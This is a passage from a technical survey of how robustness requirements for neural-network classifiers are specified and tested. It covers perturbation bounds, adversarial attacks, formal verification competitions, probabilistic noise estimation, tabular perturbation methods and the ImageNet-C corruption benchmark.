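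They also explained why tiny changes can matter. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of n inputs by a weight of average size m and adds up the results. If every input moves by ε in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by εmn. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel out, and the score typically moves by only εm√n when all weights are the same size. For an image with 150,528 values, the worst-case change is 388 times larger than the typical random one, so random noise is a weak test of the worst case.

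The precision argument justifies a bound near 1/255, but researchers soon adopted much larger ones. For handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues allowed changes of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the pixels are almost all black or white and people can still read the result. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the approach its general form. They defined a set of perturbations that the attacker may make to each input, and used adversarial training to minimise the network's error on the worst of them. Their bound was 0.3 for digits and 8/255 for the small photographs of CIFAR-10. They wanted the set to contain images that look alike to people, so the justification now rested on what a person would notice rather than what a file can store. They also noted that if every value can move by more than 0.5, an attacker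 can turn any image into the same uniform grey, which makes it impossible for a classifier to identify the original.

### What a bound of 8/255 allows

Robustness tests commonly use three distances. Here, δᵢ is the change to the i-th input value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

- L∞ is the largest change to any single value, max |δᵢ|.
- L2 is the ordinary straight-line length of the change, √(Σ δᵢ²).
- L0 is the number of values that change at all.

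The usual perturbation set for images uses L∞:

P(x) = { x′ : |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x′ᵢ ≤ 1 for every i }

Researchers call such a set a *ball*, although with L∞ it is a box, in which each value has its own interval. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, or 150,528 in all. At ε = 8/255, each value can independently increase or decrease by up to 3.1% of its range. If every value changes by the full amount, the L2 length of the change is √150,528 × 8/255, or about 12.2. The table compares this change with others to an image of the same size.

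| Change | L∞ | L2 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by 8/255 | 0.031 | 12.2 | 150,528 |
| One black pixel turns white | 1 | 1.7 | 3 |
| A black-white edge, as tall as the image, shifts by one pixel | 1 | 25.9 | 672 |
| A black patch of 50 by 50 pixels turns white | 1 | 86.6 | 7,500 |

The shifted edge makes no difference to a person, but each value along it changes by about 32 times the bound. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that, for most images, shifting the whole image by one pixel is a large change in any distance of this family. A 50% increase in brightness, which the sign classifier's brightness range allowed, also exceeds the bound. It takes a mid-grey pixel from 0.5 to 0.75, a change of about eight times the bound. A proof of robustness within 8/255 therefore gives no assurance about a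 camera that vibrates slightly or overexposes a frame.

### Searching the set for a failure

With a distance bound, testing becomes an optimisation problem: find the point in the set where the network's error is largest. The standard method, *projected gradient descent* (PGD), starts at a random point in the set and repeats one update:

x′ ← clip( x′ + α · sign(gradient of the error at x′) )

This is the gradient search described earlier, in small steps of size α. The clip operation moves any value outside its permitted interval to the nearest endpoint.

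Measured accuracy depends on how hard the tester searches for damaging perturbations. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. At 8/255, its accuracy was 56.1% against a single large step, 50.0% against seven PGD steps and 45.8% against twenty. It was 64.2% when the attacker could not use the network and instead ran seven steps on a separately trained copy. "Accuracy at 8/255" therefore means little unless the specification also states the attack and what the attacker knows. Weak searches have often led researchers to overestimate robustness. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defences that later attacks showed to be less robust than reported.

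RobustBench, a public leaderboard, addresses this by running the same attack on every network. Its standard test, AutoAttack, combines four attack algorithms. The maintainers also accept results from attacks designed against one particular defence, because they want to list the lowest accuracy anyone has achieved. In July 2026, *VanillaBench* (2026) counted 98 networks on the list for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 30 for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, at 4/255.

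The ImageNet networks lose a lot of accuracy even at this smaller bound. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) gives results for many of them on a sample of 1,000 images. One network from 2022 fell from 75.3% on unaltered images to 38.8% under AutoAttack, and one from 2023 fell from 75.0% to 53.6%. Another network's accuracy was 48.4% under 100 steps of PGD and 42.4% under AutoAttack, so testing with PGD alone would have overstated its robustness by 6 percentage points.

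These scores also apply only to the distance named in the specification. An L2 bound of 2 lets an attacker turn one pixel from black to white, which an L∞ bound of 8/255 forbids, but excludes most of the noise that the L∞ bound allows. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that ten networks from the CIFAR-10 L∞ leaderboard had an average worst-case gap of 23.5 percentage points across several distances.

### Proving that the set contains no failure

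Proof tools work on the same sets. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the form of question that these tools answer, a *verification query*. It asks for a counterexample. For the sign classifier, the query is to find an input x′ that meets two conditions:

- Input box: xᵢ − ε ≤ x′ᵢ ≤ xᵢ + ε for every i.
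- Output constraint: s_j(x′) ≥ s_y(x′) for at least one wrong class j.

Here s_j is the network's score for class j, and y is the correct class. A proof that no such input exists shows that the classifier is correct on the entire box. One set of queries in the competition uses photographs of German traffic signs, with bounds of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15 steps out of 255. Each query covers one network, one photograph and one bound, so the 45 queries cover only three photographs for each of three networks.

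The best tools combine *bound propagation* with *branch and bound*. Bound propagation estimates, layer by layer, the lowest and highest values each unit can take for inputs in the box. When these estimates are too loose, branch and bound splits the problem into cases. For example, suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1 and outputs max(0, x) + max(0, −x). Each term is between 0 and 1, so bound propagation gives an upper bound of 2, which is too loose to confirm that the output stays below 1.5. If the tool treats x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0 separately, one term is zero in each case, so the output is at most 1 and the requirement holds.

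ReLUs, units of the form max(0, ·), are very common in neural networks, and each one can double the number of cases. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved that answering such queries is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large network. In practice, a tool can often skip most of the cases. On networks with 300 ReLUs, their tool usually had to split only about a tenth of the ReLUs into cases before the rest were settled.

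### Patches, sparse noise and inputs other than images

Some attackers can change only part of an image but can change that part as much as they like, for example by putting a sticker on a sign. The bound then limits the number of changed pixels, as L0 does, or the size of a connected *patch*. A patch specification must also state the patch's shape and its allowed positions and colours.

The difficulty and value of a proof depend heavily on who chooses which pixels can change. If the tester fixes them, the set is still a box, in which every other pixel has an interval of zero width. The competition includes queries like this for VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, with randomly chosen pixels and sizes ranging from a single pixel to all 150,528 values. If the attacker chooses the pixels, there is one box for every possible choice. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels fits into a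 224 by 224 image in 175 × 175 = 30,625 positions, which a tool could in principle check one by one, but there are about 10 to the power of 40 ways to choose ten separate pixels. A proof for ten random pixels therefore provides little evidence of robustness to changes in the ten an attacker would pick.

Boxes can also describe geometric changes, but only very small ones. In one set of queries, the input box spans the lowest to the highest value that each pixel takes as a camera moves inside a room. The movements are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre, or 0.00025 degrees of rotation. The box also contains many images that no camera position would produce, because it lets each pixel vary independently.

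Percentages often suit sensor readings better than a common ε. Collins Aerospace contributed networks that estimate the remaining life of an aircraft component from sensor data. In some queries, 2 to 16 of the inputs vary by 5% to 40%, and the estimate has to stay stable. In others, the readings shift by 5% to 20%, and the estimate has to move in a stated direction. Numerical noise can't be added directly to words, so the competition's text queries represent each sentence as 30 numbers and use the smallest box that contains a given set of rewordings.

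### ACAS Xu: input ranges with a physical meaning

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers first stored the system's decisions in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, then trained 45 small networks, totaling under 3 megabytes, that could replace it. Each network receives the distance and direction to the other aircraft, that aircraft's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong left or right turn, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score.

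Katz and colleagues tested ten properties, each combining ranges for these inputs with a requirement on the output. Under two of them, the network must never output "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead in specified situations. The tool proved both properties for all 42 networks it checked them on. Each property covers every encounter within its ranges, and a pilot or regulator can judge whether those ranges are right because each input has a physical meaning.

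Two of the properties failed. One, which turned out to be too strict, required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. The tool found violations in 35 networks, but Katz and colleagues report that the behaviour was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory. The other property concerned aircraft with a large vertical separation after a "weak left" advisory. The counterexample was an input on which the network contradicted the original table, and the remedy was to retrain the network.

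The early proofs were slow. One property took about 110 hours of computing for 41 networks, and the tool timed out on the other four. The 2026 competition still uses the ten properties, in 186 queries, and allows 116 seconds per query.

A single ε suits these inputs poorly because it would apply the same limit to distances, angles and speeds unless someone rescaled them first. Katz and colleagues also tried this kind of test around five arbitrary encounters. The advisory stayed the same for all changes up to 0.1 around three of them, but it changed within 0.05 around another. They concluded that acceptable limits would have to be set individually for different inputs.

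### Results from the 2026 competition

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), lists eight participating teams. Eleven teams took part in 2026. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 queries in the main track, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers call it "vibe-coded", meaning that they had AI write the code.

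Proof tools can have bugs too. The competition organisers recorded one wrong answer or missing counterexample for the winner, 94 for the tool in fourth place and 955 for an entry still in early development. A buyer who requires a proof should therefore ask which tool produced it and whether a second tool agrees.

Rounding is a subtler source of error. Before 2026, the organisers accepted counterexamples that slightly exceeded the query's limits, to allow for the limited precision of computer arithmetic. This enlarged the perturbation set a little, so one tool could correctly prove a property while the organisers accepted another tool's counterexample to it. Since 2026, a counterexample's input has to lie exactly within the box. The organisers still accept an output discrepancy of up to 0.0001, but they no longer use such borderline cases to mark another tool's proof as wrong.

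The competition report also gives results for networks trained to make proofs easier. The table shows four of them, each tested on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The last column adds the undecided images to the proved ones, which gives the highest worst-case accuracy the network could have.

| Network and bound | Correct on unaltered images | Proved | Undecided | Possible worst-case accuracy |
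|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% | 66.0% to 72.6% |
| Wide, 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% | 60.3% to 74.6% |
| Standard width, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% | 35.5% to 36.8% |
| Wide, 8/255 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% | 34.6% to 35.9% |

At 2/255, the standard network is proven robust on almost 6 percentage points more of the images, but the ranges overlap, so the wide network may be more robust. Testers should specify whether undecided images count as failures. Guarantees at 8/255 also come with lower accuracy on unaltered images. Both networks misclassify more than two in five of them, while Mądry and colleagues' network, which came without a proof, misclassified about one in eight.

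### Whether attackers keep to the bound

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would have to keep an altered input indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling example. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to keep it watchable but can crop the picture or film a television screen. A spammer can design an image from scratch, with no original to stay close to. An attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can more easily knock the sign over or put a bag over it than compute a subtle pattern for a sticker.

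One suggested approach starts from what the attacker has to preserve. Someone streaming a particular video must preserve its content, while a spammer needs only to deliver an advertisement. A person trying to get past a face-recognition camera and a guard must look unsuspicious, but a thief unlocking a stolen phone in private need not. The set of inputs the attacker can use is not a ball around a given image in any of these cases.

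Gilmer and colleagues also doubt that the protection justifies the loss of accuracy on unaltered images. Mądry and colleagues' larger CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% accuracy on these images after ordinary training, but 87.3% after training on worst-case noise. A car with a similar loss would misread more of the ordinary signs it passes every day, in exchange for resistance to an attack that few people have a reason to use. This criticism concerns security claims, and Gilmer and colleagues accept that there are other reasons to study small perturbations.

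### Whether nearby inputs mean the same thing

A distance bound also assumes that no change within it alters the correct label. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, tested this assumption on the standard collection of handwritten digits, whose images have 784 pixels. A 3 and a 7 differ in only 63 pixels, and a 7 and a 9 are 3.21 apart in L2. Changing every pixel by 0.25 leaves a digit readable but moves it 7 away in L2, so a noisy 7 is farther from the original than a 9 is. In L∞, both pairs of different digits are at or near the maximum distance, at 1.0 and 0.996, which is an argument for using L∞.

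But a wide L∞ bound also allows changes that alter which digit people see. For each digit, Tramèr and colleagues found the most similar image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, and used it to build an altered version of the original within the bound. With a bound of 0.3, people gave a new label to 21% of the altered digits. With a bound of 0.4, they relabelled 37%, or 88% when a person made the alterations by hand. One network had a mathematical guarantee that covered 87% of the test images at 0.4, but it agreed with people on only 60% of the automatically altered digits and 12% of the handmade ones.

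No simple change of distance would remove this problem. Tramèr and colleagues show that constructing a distance that always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes is as hard as building a perfect classifier. Anyone with such a distance could classify a new image by finding the nearest labelled one.

How much this matters depends on the size of the bound. In a photograph from ImageNet, Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple at an L2 distance of 19. Changes within 8/255 in a 224 by 224 image have an L2 distance of at most 12.2, so that bound excludes the pineapple. Tramèr and colleagues expect the conflict to appear in photographs once developers can make networks robust to much larger changes.

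### The ball as a minimum requirement

Despite both objections, a small ball can still serve as a minimum requirement. If changing each pixel value by up to 3% cannot alter what a sign means, a classifier that changes its answer under such a perturbation has made a mistake, even if it withstands other perturbations. The requirement is also precise enough for two laboratories to run the same test and for a tool to try to prove that a classifier meets it. Mądry and colleagues similarly begin by stating exactly which attacks are permitted and leave better measures of visual similarity to later research.

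Whether a product has to meet this minimum depends on who controls its inputs. A filter for uploaded images needs to pass, because an attacker can set every value in the file and so reach any point in the ball. Passing is far from sufficient, since the attacker can also crop or redraw the image. A person at the roadside cannot set the pixel values in a car's camera one by one, so a developer of the sign classifier with a limited budget may reasonably accept some failures at 8/255 and work on fog, glare and dirty lenses instead.

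## Random noise in measurements and tables

A thermometer that reads 20.0°C may be slightly wrong, and an error of 0.1°C is much more likely than an error of 1°C. A distance bound cannot express this difference in likelihood, because it treats all changes within the bound alike. For measurement error, a specification can instead include a probability distribution over perturbations and a maximum acceptable failure rate.

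Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, define robustness this way for a single prediction. If e is a random error drawn from a distribution D(x), the prediction for input x has robustness 1 − P, where

P = Pr[ f(x + e) ≠ f(x) ]

The noise distribution can differ between inputs. For example, a sensor may be noisier at high temperatures. Like Zhao's rule, this definition needs no correct label. Scher and Trügler give the example of an insurer whose model rejects an applicant. If the applicant objects, the insurer can show that slightly different data would have led to the same decision. The insurer can also have a person review the least robust cases before anyone objects.

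### Why the nearest failure is a poor guide

Some robustness scores use the distance from an input to its nearest adversarial example. Scher and Trügler show that such a score can misjudge robustness to random noise, because it takes only one direction into account.

Suppose a model approves a loan only if two measurements both exceed their thresholds, and each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. One applicant is 1 unit above one threshold and far above the other, while a second applicant is 1 unit above both. The smallest error that would reverse the approval is 1 unit for both applicants, but noise reverses it 16% of the time for the first and 29% of the time for the second.

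The direction of the noise matters even if the boundary between approval and rejection is a straight line. For an applicant 1 unit from the line, the chance that noise reverses the decision is 2.3% if the noise perpendicular to the line has a standard deviation of 0.5, and 31% if it has a standard deviation of 2.

Scher and Trügler compared the two measures on a small flower dataset (Iris) and a radar dataset (Ionosphere), drawing 10,000 noisy copies of each test input. The measures partly differed in which predictions they rated most robust, and how much they differed depended on the size of the noise. Replacing independent errors with correlated ones changed the robustness scores on the flower data but made little difference on the radar data.

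Scher and Trügler's third experiment used a realistic error distribution. A neural network used ten weather variables to estimate whether visibility at Graz airport in Austria was below 10 km. The weather data included ten slightly different reconstructions of the atmosphere at each point in time, and Scher and Trügler used the differences to estimate the errors' sizes and correlations. Under noise drawn from this distribution, many predictions almost never changed, and none changed more than half the time. However, ten reconstructions can differ in at most nine independent directions, so with ten variables the fitted noise leaves at least one direction untested.

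### Noise for a table of customers

Tables often mix amounts, counts and categories, which need different kinds of noise. *Assessing robustness of machine learning models using covariate perturbations* (Prakash R, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for such tables, developed at the bank Wells Fargo. The paper demonstrates the method on models that predict which credit card customers in Taiwan will default.

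For continuous columns, the method makes many noisy copies of each customer, 100 in the experiments. The change in column j is

Δⱼ = b · σⱼ · εⱼ

where σⱼ is the column's standard deviation and b is the *budget*, such as 5%. The ε values come from a normal distribution with the same correlations as the columns themselves, so columns that usually rise together also tend to rise together in the noisy copies. The method can move values that fall outside the observed range back to its nearest end. An adaptive version adds less noise where customers are closely packed and more where they are sparse.

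For discrete columns, the method rounds each noisy value to a whole number. If ages have a standard deviation of 10 years, a 5% budget changes about a third of them. With the same budget, a count with a standard deviation of 1 would almost never change, so Prakash R and colleagues increase the noise for discrete columns.

Categories have no natural distance between them, so the method treats two categories as close if their customers default at similar rates. The default rate is 23.5% for customers with a university education, 25.6% for high school and 19.7% for graduate school, which makes university closer to high school than to graduate school. The method scales the distances in each column so that the largest is 1, then adds them up across columns. It picks replacements from the combinations that occur in the training data and whose total distance is within the budget. Changing categories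 jointly in this way avoids impossible records, such as a Sunday marked as a working day.

The scaling has odd effects, however. Default rates differ by up to 18 percentage points between education levels but only 2.4 between marital statuses, yet both maximum gaps count as a distance of 1. With the 20% budget in the main experiment, a married customer can become "other" but not single, and a customer's sex never changes. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, leave categories unchanged because changing a person's gender, for example, changes the meaning of the record.

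The robustness measure compares each noisy prediction with the original one. For customer i with K noisy copies, the volatility is

rᵢ = √[ (1/K) · Σₖ ( f(xᵢ + Δᵢₖ) − f(xᵢ) )² ]

and the model's score, ArPPV, is the average of rᵢ over all customers. For example, if a model predicts a 20% risk of default and four noisy copies give 18%, 20%, 21% and 25%, the volatility is 2.7 points. ArPPV has no fixed upper limit, so Prakash R and colleagues consider it more useful for comparing models than for judging one alone.

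### Why the noise has to be small

A model that gives every customer the same risk has zero volatility but is useless, like the program that outputs "30" for every image. A good model should respond when a customer's debts double, but not when a bill changes slightly. Prakash R and colleagues therefore test only with small perturbation budgets, where a large response is more likely to indicate fragility.

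Small perturbation budgets do not completely separate unjustified volatility from justified sensitivity, because a model with a justified sharp threshold is also volatile near that threshold. Prakash R and colleagues therefore find the customers with the most volatile predictions, vary one column at a time, and check whether the prediction moves steadily in one direction. In a model built from decision trees, the predicted risk repeatedly rose and fell as the latest bill changed slightly. A neural network had learned a similar overall relationship but responded more smoothly.

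The budget can also change which model looks more robust. With little noise in the numeric columns, the neural network was more stable than the tree model, but the network's volatility rose faster as the noise increased. A specification that requires one model to be more stable than another should therefore state the budget.

### When two columns are linked

Varying one column alone shows how the model uses that column, but it can mislead when columns are linked. Suppose income and loan size have a correlation of 0.8, and a model calculates risk as loan size minus income, both measured in standard deviations. A second model adds two monthly bills with the same correlation. The table shows the standard deviation of the change in each model's score when the noise in each affected column has a standard deviation of 1.

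| Noise | Loan size minus income | Sum of two bills |
|---|---|---|
| One column only | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Both columns, independent | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Both columns, correlation 0.8 | 0.63 | 1.90 |

Raising a customer's loan without raising their income produces an unusual customer, and the score changes more than it would between two typical customers. The credit card data contain groups of closely related columns, including six monthly bills. Changing only one bill understates the change in score because the model spreads its weight across the related bills. Prakash R and colleagues tested three models with a 5% budget and the same noise level for every customer, and found that correlated noise produced 12% to 17% more volatility than independent noise.

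Whether to correlate the noise across variables depends on what the noise represents. A clerk who mistypes an income does not change the loan, so a test for typing errors should vary income alone. A test of whether similar customers get similar scores should preserve the correlation between income and loan. The Wells Fargo method suits that test because it uses correlations between customers' *values*. Simulating measurement error requires the correlations between *errors*, which the weather reconstructions provided.

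### How many trials a rare failure needs

Random sampling can estimate how often failures occur, however many dimensions the input has. With n samples, the standard error of the estimate is √[P(1 − P)/n], where P is the probability of failure. If P is 5%, 10,000 samples give a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points, whether the input is a table with four columns or an image with thousands of pixels. Scher and Trügler consider random sampling unsuitable for inputs with many dimensions because there is too much space to explore, which is a problem when the goal is to find every failure.

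Rare failures are harder to estimate. If n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, which approximates the earlier formula for draws without a failure when the rate is small. Showing that failures are rarer than one in a million therefore takes about three million trials with no failures, or about 4.7 million with one.

This can be slow even for a single input. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) reports that five million samples took about an hour on an image classifier with two million parameters. At that speed, testing a limit of one in a million would take about 36 minutes per image, and one in a billion would take about 25 days.

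### Multilevel splitting

Webb and colleagues reduce the work by breaking one rare event into a series of more common ones. They measure how close each noisy copy is to failure by subtracting the network's score for the correct class from its highest score for a wrong class. A result of zero or more counts as a failure. The procedure is:

1. Draw N noisy copies of the input from the specified distribution.
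2. Set a level that the tenth of the copies closest to failure reach, and discard the rest.
3. Duplicate the survivors until there are N copies again.
4. Move each copy in small random steps, rejecting any step that takes it below the level. A further acceptance rule keeps the copies in line with the specified distribution.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches zero, then multiply the fractions that survived each stage.

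If each of six stages has a probability of 0.1, the overall probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. With 1,000 independent copies per stage, the standard error would be about 23% of the estimate. Plain sampling would need about 18.5 million trials for the same precision.

The saving is smaller in practice because every move requires another run of the network. In one experiment, Webb and colleagues used 10,000 copies and 1,000 moves per copy, or 10 million runs per stage and about 50 million for a failure rate of one in a million. If the tester only needs to show that the rate is below the limit, the three million plain trials above take fewer runs. For a rate of one in a trillion, splitting at these settings needs about 110 million runs, while plain sampling needs three trillion.

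Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Of 500 properties, 172 had known violations. Splitting found violations of all 172, typically in about three seconds per property, while plain sampling with ten billion samples took about three minutes and missed eight.

The method assumes that the moves spread the copies throughout the region above each level. If the failures form an isolated pocket, the copies may never reach it. The theory also assumes that the closeness measure varies continuously, but decision trees give the same score to whole ranges of inputs, so many copies can tie. When the running estimate falls below a preset minimum, the algorithm stops and reports zero, so a result of zero does not prove that no failures exist.

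### Testing against a limit with fewer runs

A tester who only needs a pass or fail can use far fewer runs. The method in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) replaces only the copy furthest from failure at each step. The network fails if every copy becomes a failure within a set number of steps, and otherwise passes. That number depends on the failure limit and the acceptable risk of a wrong pass.

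With two copies, a limit of one in ten billion and a 1% risk of a wrong pass, the test takes at most 64 steps. At 40 moves per step, that is about 2,600 runs of the network, compared with 46 billion plain trials. But the 1% guarantee holds only if the moves make each new copy practically independent of the copy it came from.

An experiment on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks described earlier suggests that this condition can fail. Tit and colleagues set the limit at 10⁻⁵⁰ and compared their results with those of a formal proof tool on 225 combinations of network and property. The sampling test passed all 107 cases that the tool had proved, but it also passed nine of the 112 that the tool had rejected. Tit and colleagues conclude that the limit was still too high to exclude these failures. However, these networks have only five inputs, so with evenly spread noise, a cube-shaped failure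 region with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ would cover about one ten-billionth of each input's range. It is at least as plausible that the copies never reached the failures. Ten repeated runs gave the same decisions, but they would all have this weakness.

*Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2023) uses the network's gradients to guide the moves. In a simple model with a known failure rate, this clearly improved estimates when the rate was one in a trillion, but when it was one in a million, the advantage disappeared as the number of runs grew. The ISO draft cites the 2018 splitting method and the 2021 test as examples of how to estimate failure probabilities.

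### Where the distribution comes from

All these estimates depend on the specified noise distribution. For a sensor, this can come from the data sheet and repeat measurements. A data sheet may state an accuracy of ±1°C without saying whether this is a hard limit or covers 95% of readings. Repeat measurements under fixed conditions show the random scatter but not a constant error, such as one caused by poor calibration. Detecting a constant error requires comparison with a more accurate instrument.

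Small mistakes in the noise distribution matter most for rare failures. For example, if a system fails when a thermometer reads more than 2.5°C too high, its failure rate in testing depends on how often the distribution produces errors that large. The *Laplace distribution* in the table has a sharper peak than the normal distribution and produces extreme errors more often.

| Assumed error | Chance of failure |
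|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 0.5°C | 1 in 3.5 million |
| Normal, standard deviation 0.6°C | 1 in 65,000 |
| Laplace, standard deviation 0.5°C | 1 in 2,400 |

Twenty repeat measurements could not reliably tell these error distributions apart. Even if the errors are normal, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 24% below to 46% above the measured one. Running the simulation longer would only give a more precise answer for the assumed distribution. A claim of one failure in a million therefore needs evidence about extreme errors, such as long-term records from many sensors.

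If the size of the noise is uncertain, testers can report results over a range of sizes. Levene and Harris plot a 95% upper limit on a network's squared error, relative to its error without noise, as the noise grows. For a breast cancer classifier, the limit reached double the original error when the noise in every column was 0.30 of that column's standard deviation. For a heart disease classifier, it stayed below double even when the noise equaled each column's standard deviation.

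Levene and Harris also condense the curves into a single index, which is less reliable because it doesn't measure how far the error rises. The index ranks a model of cancer deaths as the most robust of five and the heart disease classifier fourth, although the cancer model's error doubled at 0.055, earlier than any other model's.

The shape of the distribution may also be unknown. The ISO draft's example of a noise test uses normal and uniform noise, but testing both may reveal little. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (*Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, 2025) tested the image classifier ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 16/255 per pixel value. For images it classified correctly without noise, it also classified correctly 95.3% of copies with normal noise, 97.2% with uniform noise and 95.1% with Laplace noise. They then trained an algorithm to find a more damaging distribution within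 the same limit, and the score fell to 76.3%. ResNet50, a larger network, scored lower than ResNet18 under all three standard distributions but higher (86.8%) under the distribution trained against it.

Wang and colleagues' estimate is not a guaranteed minimum, although they describe it as conservative. In theory, noise that can adapt to each image should do at least as much damage as noise that ignores the image. In their experiments, however, ResNet18 scored 84.2% with adaptive noise and 73.3% with noise that ignored the image, so the algorithm had not found the worst adaptive distribution. They also show mathematically that if the set includes every distribution within the limit, the result equals worst-case robustness.

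A specification for a real sensor can avoid that extreme by including only distributions consistent with the evidence. For the thermometer, these might be normal and Laplace errors with standard deviations from 0.4 to 0.7°C, and the system would have to meet the failure limit under all of them. The test should also include distributions that the developer did not use in training, particularly now that methods such as *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) train networks to reduce the same failure probability that Webb and colleagues measure.

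## ImageNet-C: a fixed list of graded image corruptions

No data sheet gives an error distribution for fog or a badly focused lens. A specification can instead list such changes and fix a few strengths for each, so that every tester uses the same images. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a test set that does this for photographs.

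### Fifteen corruptions, five severities

The main list has 15 corruptions in four families. The last column of the table shows how often AlexNet misclassified the altered images, averaged over all strengths, for the least and most damaging corruption in each family.

| Family | Corruptions | AlexNet's average error |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise | 88.6% to 92.3% |
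| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | 78.6% to 82.6% |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | 56.5% to 86.7% |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression | 60.7% to 85.3% |

ImageNet-C applies each of its 15 corruptions at five *severities* to ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, so a full test covers 75 altered copies of the set, or 3.75 million images. Some corruptions also vary randomly within a severity. For example, each photograph gets its own fog pattern.

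The list precisely defines the perturbations and the expected response, which is the correct label, but it has no passing score. Its weighting is also crude, because Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as an average that reflects how often each corruption occurs in the real world, yet their score gives the blur from a camera moving quickly towards an object the same weight as a change in daylight.

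Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the listed corruptions and ask developers who do so to disclose it, but they allow training on any other images and distortions. They supply four extra corruptions for tuning, one per family. A companion test, ImageNet-P, measures stability by counting how often a network's label changes during short sequences in which a photograph changes slightly from frame to frame. ResNet-18 switched labels between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time when the image gradually changed size.

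### Why equal levels are not equally hard

Hendrycks and Dietterich say that the severities range from negligible to "pulverizing", but give no procedure for choosing them. Each level is a setting in the program that generates the corruption, such as fog thickness or blur radius. The numbers 1 to 5 therefore rank strength only within one corruption, and level 3 fog is not necessarily as hard as level 3 blur.

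Two corruptions that are equally hard for one network may not be equally hard for another. AlexNet's average error was 81.9% on fog and 82.0% on defocus blur, but the published scores for ResNet-50, a later network, imply average errors of about 54% on fog and 62% on defocus blur.

Later lists calibrate their levels. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) sets five levels for each of six new distortions so that the accuracy of either people or a standard network falls gradually from near perfect to chance. The meaning of each level therefore depends on the people or network used in the calibration. A product specification can instead define levels by a physical quantity, as in the earlier fog example, with a range based on what people can still recognise or on operating conditions.

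### The corruption error

Because some corruptions are harder than others, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors by AlexNet's. If E₁ to E₅ are the model's error rates at the five severities of one corruption and A₁ to A₅ are AlexNet's, the *corruption error* is

CE = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅)

Suppose a model's error rates in fog are 20%, 25%, 32%, 41% and 52%, which add up to 170 points, and AlexNet's add up to 420. The model's corruption error for fog is 170/420, or 40.5%. The average of the corruption errors for all 15 corruptions is the *mean corruption error*, or mCE.

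The model's average error rate in fog is 34%, which is lower than its corruption error of 40.5%. Summing the errors also hides how they vary with severity. A second model with error rates of 5%, 5%, 10%, 60% and 90% has the same corruption error, although it is more accurate than the first in thin fog and misclassifies most images in thick fog. Brown and colleagues recommend plotting performance against the size of the perturbation, which would show this difference.

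Dividing by AlexNet's errors also changes how much each corruption counts. Lowering a model's average error by one point reduces its corruption error by 1.8 points for brightness, where AlexNet did fairly well, but by only 1.1 points for impulse noise.

Finally, a network can improve its score just by being more accurate on clean images. ResNet-50's corruption error for JPEG compression is 77%, lower than AlexNet's 100%, even though compression raised ResNet-50's error by more. ResNet-50's error rose 23 points, from 23.9% to about 47%, while AlexNet's rose 17 points, from 43.5% to 60.7%. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also report a *relative* corruption error, which subtracts each network's clean error first. By that measure, ResNet-50 scores 132% on JPEG compression, worse than AlexNet's 100%.

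### Scores in 2019 and since

ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7%, compared with 100% for AlexNet by definition, but its relative score was 105.0%. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness had barely changed between the two networks and that most of the improvement came from better accuracy on clean images. Some larger networks improved on both measures, such as ResNeXt-101, which had an mCE of 62.2% and a relative score of 80.1%.

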